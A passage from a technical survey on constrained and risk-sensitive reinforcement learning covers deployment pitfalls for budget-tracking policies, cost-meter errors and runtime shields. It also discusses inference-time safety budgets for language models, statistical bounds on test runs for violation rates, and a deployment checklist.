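| *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* | $K$ runs, CVaR of total reward | Finite model; continuous returns for the better bound | $\sqrt{SAK}/\alpha$, or $\sqrt{SAK/\alpha}$ | No constraint |
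| Mortensen and Talebi | Simulator, nested OCE of discounted reward | Finite model, $g$ finite everywhere | Error $\epsilon$ after about $1/\epsilon^2$ samples | No constraint |

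## Running a trained policy and testing whether its limit holds

An agent trained on an augmented state still needs the added variable at every step after training. The code that supplies this variable must use the same update rule and units as in training. Otherwise, the agent can violate the limit even if its policy is optimal.

### What has to run alongside the policy

A CVaR policy needs the starting threshold that the outer search found. In the two-step example, the best policy starts at 4. If it starts at 0, it always gambles, and its CVaR rises from 11.5 to 12.5. The mistake is hard to notice because every action is still optimal for the wrong threshold. A different risk level needs a different starting threshold.

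A policy that takes its remaining budget as an input needs a counter that resets at the start of each run and subtracts every cost. Scaling errors are easy to make. Sootla and colleagues divide the remaining budget by its starting value, so the input starts at 1. If training used a budget of 60, a run with a budget of 40 must start at 40/60, or about 0.67, and each unit of cost must still lower the input by 1/60. Code that divides by 40 instead starts the run at 1, the input that represented a budget of 60 during training.

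A-CRL must keep updating its multipliers for as long as the policy runs and preserve their values across restarts. In the monitoring problem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, a controller that resets the multipliers to zero every 200 steps never gets past the slow start, so the agent never meets either of the problem's requirements.

A multiplier can also adjust a policy from outside. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network that adapts to an unfamiliar task from its record of past runs, without any change to its weights. A second output of the network predicts the immediate cost $\hat c(a)$ of each action, and the program changes the action probabilities to

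$$\pi_\lambda(a)\ \propto\ \pi(a)\,e^{-\lambda\hat c(a)}.$$

If two actions are equally likely and have predicted costs of 0 and 1, setting $\lambda=2$ lowers the probability of the costlier one from 50 to 12 per cent. The multiplier $\lambda$ starts at zero and changes after each run in proportion to the run's cost minus the budget. Adjusting it this way reduced the share of runs over budget in all five test environments, compared with keeping it at zero. This adjustment does not guarantee that a run stays within budget, because $\hat c$ predicts the cost of only the next step. With a simulated four-legged robot, however, the average cost rose.

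### When cost readings fail

If cost readings lag by five steps and no step costs more than 1, the meter may overstate the remaining budget by up to 5 units. A robot with a limit of 25 can allow for this by starting with a budget of 20, provided it can stop incurring costs as soon as the meter reaches zero.

Systematic errors add up over a run. A sensor that registers only 80 per cent of hazard time raises a budget of 25 to an effective 31.25, and one that misses 0.01 units per step misses 10 units over 1,000 steps. Random errors do less harm because they partly cancel. With a standard deviation of 0.1 per step, their sum over 1,000 steps has a standard deviation of about 3.

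If the readings stop altogether, the meter stays where it is, and the agent keeps acting as if it had incurred no further cost. A safer program counts the largest plausible cost for every step without a reading. The budget then runs out early, but the true cost stays within it.

When a task has no clear end, the designer must decide when to reset the meter. Suppose a patrolling robot is allowed 25 units of hazard time per hour, and the meter resets on the hour. The robot can use 25 units just before the reset and another 25 just after, spending 50 units in the hazard zone almost without a break. Preventing this requires a record of when each cost occurred, which makes the state larger. If only the long-run average matters, a multiplier avoids the problem.

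Discounting the meter is a poor substitute for a reset. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) limit the expected excess over a budget and compare discounted and undiscounted meters. The discounted version performed much worse than every other variant they tried. They point out that the usual limits apply to undiscounted totals and that the discounted update inflates early costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 1 at the first step counts as about 152 after 500 steps, so the agent has to learn over a far wider range of inputs. They have no theoretical explanation for why the undiscounted meter does better.

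A policy with a correct meter can still break its limit if the environment differs from training. Suppose a short route never used more than 10 units in training. A robot with 12 units left will take it, and will break the limit if the route now uses 20. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026), policies for simulated diabetes patients met their limits in training but often broke safety requirements on new patients. Adding a shield that uses a learned model of the patient to filter out unsafe actions increased the time that glucose stayed in the target range by 13 to 14 per cent for two strong algorithms.

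*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield for changing traffic. The shield divides the remaining budget by the remaining time to get a limit for the next step, tightens that limit in dense or rapidly changing traffic, and replaces actions that would exceed it with a safer fallback. With 15 units of budget and 500 steps left, the limit is 0.03 per step before any tightening. This rule suits costs that build up gradually. If each action has a cost of either 0 or 1, the rule blocks every action with a cost of 1 until only about 15 steps remain.

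### One policy for several budgets

Sootla and colleagues trained policies at a budget of 60 and ran them at 40 and 80 to test how well they transfer to new budgets. The results were similar to those of policies trained at the new budgets, but a few runs went over budget. Policies trained on budgets drawn evenly from 5 to 100 stayed within budget more reliably.

The difference makes sense, because a run that starts with a budget of 60 units may later have 40 left, but rarely while it is at the starting position. It never has 80 left, so the network has to extrapolate at that budget.

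Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained a policy on budgets drawn from 0 to 30. They also learned a separate multiplier for each starting budget, since a tight budget may need a higher penalty than a loose one. On a task in which a car must reach goals among hazards, this policy exceeded a budget of 25 in 9.4 per cent of runs, compared with 0.7 per cent for policies trained only for that budget. The policy trained on many budgets also had a higher return (33.3 against 30.1).

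In a harder version of the task, the car has separate budgets for hazards, for touching vases and for moving them. Raising only the hazard budget from 0 to 25 increased hazard cost from 2.7 to 5.9 and hardly changed the cost of moving vases. With a budget of 15 for each kind of harm, the car earned a reward of 14.2 at a total cost of 12.5, compared with a reward of 12.5 at a cost of 17.2 for a policy with one shared budget.

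Varied budgets improve results on some tasks but not all. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues compared training data collected at the maximum budget with data collected at random budgets. In a grid world, the random-budget data covered all 400 counted combinations of target return and remaining budget, while the maximum-budget data covered 179. Random budgets improved both return and cost there and on one running task. On the other three tasks, return or cost got worse for at least one of the two methods they trained.

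A policy doesn't need to track its accumulated cost to meet a limit on average cost, so it can take the limit itself as a fixed input. In *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) collect data at a few limits and estimate the values for limits in between. They assume that each value is a product of two sets of features, one for the state and action and one for the limit. Under this assumption, their error bound shrinks as the number of training limits grows.

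If a user enters a budget the agent cannot meet from the starting state, the policy will exceed it without warning. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) deals with this by defining, for each budget, the set of states from which the agent can stay within it. A program could check that the starting state is in this set before accepting a budget.

### After the budget is spent

Moghimi and Ávila Pires point out that Sauté RL's flat penalty, like a chance constraint, treats all violations as equally bad. A robot that is over budget therefore has no reason to limit further harm, and training gives the agent little information about which violations are worse. If an agent that is over budget can end a run early, it gains by doing so as soon as possible, even by crashing, because each further step incurs a penalty of $n$.

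A penalty proportional to the excess avoids both problems. Jiang and colleagues penalise each further unit of cost, and Moghimi and Ávila Pires penalise the expected excess. The agent may still accept more harm if the reward for it exceeds the penalty.

Another option is to block costly actions. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) describes a shield that does this for software agents defending a computer network. The shield blocks every action with an estimated immediate cost above zero, but only after a budget has run out. An agent with 1 unit left can still take an action that costs 5, so the shield alone does not guarantee that the agent stays within budget, and the paper relies on measured violation rates.

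*Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) instead removes actions that do not fit the remaining budget. This guarantees that the policy stays within the limit if doing nothing is always possible and uses none of the budget. That condition is realistic for a budget of interventions, such as doses of a drug, but not for hazards like low blood sugar or a collision, which can follow from doing nothing.

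A physical robot therefore needs a separate plan for after a violation, such as stopping, calling an operator or taking the route with the lowest remaining cost. To learn such a plan, the agent needs training runs that start with the budget already spent. The meter should also record negative values, because if it stops at zero, an excess of 1 and an excess of 100 give the same reading.

### A safety budget for generated text

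A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies Sauté RL's construction to this process. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. A reward model rates the helpfulness of the finished response, while a cost model scores harm as the text grows. The remaining budget starts at 10, and the harm scores reduce it.

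InferenceGuard searches over possible continuations without changing the language model's weights. It generates 128 candidate blocks of 32 tokens, heavily penalizes candidates that have used up the budget, and continues from the best quarter. If no candidate is safe, it tries again without the tokens that the failed candidates used at the same positions.

Some cost models can score only complete responses. For these, Ji and colleagues train a critic, a smaller network that reads the language model's internal state and the remaining budget. It predicts whether the response will end within budget and how helpful it will be.

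The budget helps only if the search looks ahead. Ji and colleagues also added it to two methods that choose one token at a time, where it didn't help. The budget has no influence in those methods until it runs out, and by then it is too late to fix the response.

As in Sauté RL, the guarantee of staying within budget with probability one applies to an optimal policy under an infinite penalty, not to a search over 128 candidates with a finite penalty. The theorem also defines safety by the cost model, so a harmful response with a low cost score counts as safe. The proof assumes that costs are never negative, but the average costs reported for one of the two language models are negative for every method.

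Ji and colleagues tested two small open models, Alpaca and Beaver, on a public set of safety prompts. Only Beaver had safety training. In the table, "safe" is the share of responses with a total cost of at most 10, and every search uses 128 candidates.

| Method | Alpaca: reward | Alpaca: safe | Alpaca: seconds | Beaver: reward | Beaver: safe | Beaver: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 6.15 | 29.5% | 1.1 | 5.83 | 75.9% | 1.2 |
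| Block search, fixed multiplier | 6.58 | 50.2% | 32 | 8.63 | 87.4% | 64 |
| Block search, budget | 8.29 | 58.9% | 39 | 10.31 | 97.4% | 39 |
| InferenceGuard | 7.08 | 88.1% | 65 | 10.26 | 99.7% | 39 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 | 91.0% | 71 | 10.27 | 100% | 39 |

The budget gave better results than the fixed multiplier on both models, although a better-tuned multiplier might have narrowed the gap. On Alpaca, 9 per cent of responses still exceeded the budget, so the almost-sure limit did not hold there. Each response also took 30 to 65 times as long as it did without a search.

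The same cost model guided the search and graded the results. The safety rates therefore show how well InferenceGuard satisfies that model, and the search may favour responses that the model wrongly scores as harmless. Human graders or a different cost model would provide better evidence of safety. A response can also have a low cost without being useful. A method that chose single tokens by their cost score had a safety rate of 98.4 per cent on Beaver, but its average reward was close to zero and the printed examples are barely readable. The tests also leave out prompts designed to defeat the safeguards, but Ji and colleagues plan to study such prompts later.

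*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) again uses a multiplier, but calibrates it on a small set of examples. It ranks responses by their reward minus the multiplier times their cost. The method worked best when choosing among several complete responses, where it came close to methods that retrain the model. When it guides individual tokens, the theory no longer guarantees that the constraint holds. Like any method with a single multiplier, it also limits the average cost, not the cost of each response.

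### How many test runs are enough

Suppose each test run breaks the limit with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. After a clean test, the 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the rate at which this probability equals 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n.$$

| Test runs | Upper bound after no violations | Upper bound after one violation |
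|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

A tester needs about 3,000 runs without a violation to show that the violation rate is below 0.1 per cent, or about 4,700 runs if one of them has a violation. No number of clean runs can show that the rate is zero. If InferenceGuard with the critic on Beaver had no violations on any of the 3,400 test prompts, the upper bound on its violation rate would be about 0.09 per cent. That bound would apply only to similar prompts and the same cost model.

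These bounds hold only if the tester fixes the policy and the number of runs in advance. A policy that breaks the limit in 3 per cent of runs has a 4.8 per cent chance of passing a test of 100 runs. If someone tests 20 saved versions that are each this unsafe, the chance that at least one passes is 62 per cent. The chosen version therefore needs another test on new runs.

Runs can also fail to be independent. Runs on one machine on one afternoon share the same weather and wear. If the multiplier carries over from run to run, each run also depends on the ones before it. The tester then has to repeat the whole deployment from its initial multiplier and count each deployment as one observation.

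### Runs, seeds and claims about a method

Many papers train five policies with different random seeds and test each one 100 times. The 100 runs of one policy are evidence only about that policy, so a claim that the training method produces safe policies rests on a sample of five. Even if all five are safe, the same formula gives an upper bound of 45 per cent on the probability that the method produces an unsafe policy.

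Pooling the 500 test runs hides this. If one training run in ten produces a policy that often breaks the limit, there is a 59 per cent chance that none of five seeds will produce such a policy, however many test runs each policy gets. Even if differences between policies account for only 10 per cent of the variance in outcomes, 500 test runs from five seeds carry about as much information about the method as 46 independent runs.

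Kwon, Moeini and colleagues report results for each seed. Their method had a lower average cost than the method without a multiplier in all five environments. But its cost was lower on all three seeds in only two environments, and on two of the three seeds in the others. If the two methods were equally good, theirs would still do better on at least two of three seeds half the time.

### Measuring tail risk

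An estimate of CVaR depends on only a few runs. At $\alpha=0.05$, a test of 100 runs has five in the tail. The robot described earlier, whose runs cost 0, 20 or 100, has a CVaR of 52. Only 2 per cent of its runs cost 100, so 13 per cent of tests with 100 runs include none of them. In those tests, the estimated CVaR is at most 20, and the robot appears to meet a budget of 25. With 1,000 runs, the estimate has a standard error of about 7.

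The usual estimate is also too low on average, because it picks the threshold $\eta$ that gives the smallest result on the test data. A tester can avoid this by choosing $\eta$ from one set of runs, then using it in the CVaR formula on a separate set. For any fixed $\eta$, the average of this estimate is at least the true CVaR, so any bias overstates the risk.

A guarantee needs a known maximum cost, because no test can rule out rare, extreme costs. For the robot, suppose the maximum is 100 and $\eta=20$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, then adds a margin of 62 to the estimate after 1,000 runs, so those runs guarantee little about the tail. Reducing the margin to 6.2 takes 100,000 runs. Methods that use more information about the distribution can give tighter bounds.

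### Why mean cost is a poor report

On the car task, Moghimi and Ávila Pires also trained a version of their method that limits only the average cost. Its mean cost was 24.4, just within the budget of 25, but 36.4 per cent of its runs went over budget, and those runs cost 46 on average. Someone who needs each trip to stay within 25 units therefore can't rely on the mean.

The violation rate alone can mislead as well. The expected excess combines how often a policy goes over budget with how far:

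$$\mathbb E[(C-d)_+]=\Pr(C>d)\;\mathbb E[C-d\mid C>d].$$

With the four-legged robot, the method of Kwon, Moeini and colleagues exceeded its budget in 18.4 per cent of runs, compared with 35.6 per cent for the method without a multiplier. The expected excess was about 2.2 for both, because their method's violations were less frequent but about twice as large. On another running task, their method had a lower mean cost and smaller violations, but it exceeded its budget more often.

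Policies that try to maximize reward often end up close to the limit, where small errors can determine whether they stay within it. Meng Feng argues in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2025) that cost estimates from limited data often fail near the boundary and cause many of the violations in constrained learning. Training with a slightly smaller budget than the real one leaves room for these errors.

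### A checklist for deployment

- Before testing, write down the limit, the budget, the risk level, the range of starting states and what ends a run.
- Save the starting threshold, the budget scale or the multipliers together with the policy, and check that they survive a restart.
- Compare the cost meter with an independent measurement. Then test the system with late, missing and biased readings.
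- Accept only budgets within the training range that are feasible from the starting state, and test the smallest and largest of them.
- Start some runs with the budget already spent, and check that the agent limits further harm.
- Choose the policy first, then test it on fresh runs. Plan for about 3,000 clean runs to show a violation rate below 0.1 per cent.
- To make a claim about a training method, train many policies and report the results for each seed.
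- Report the return, the mean cost, the violation rate with its upper bound, the expected excess and the highest cost. For CVaR, also give the number of runs in the tail.
- If a learned model supplies the costs, have people or a different model grade a sample of the results.
- Repeat the tests when the machine, its sensors or its surroundings change.
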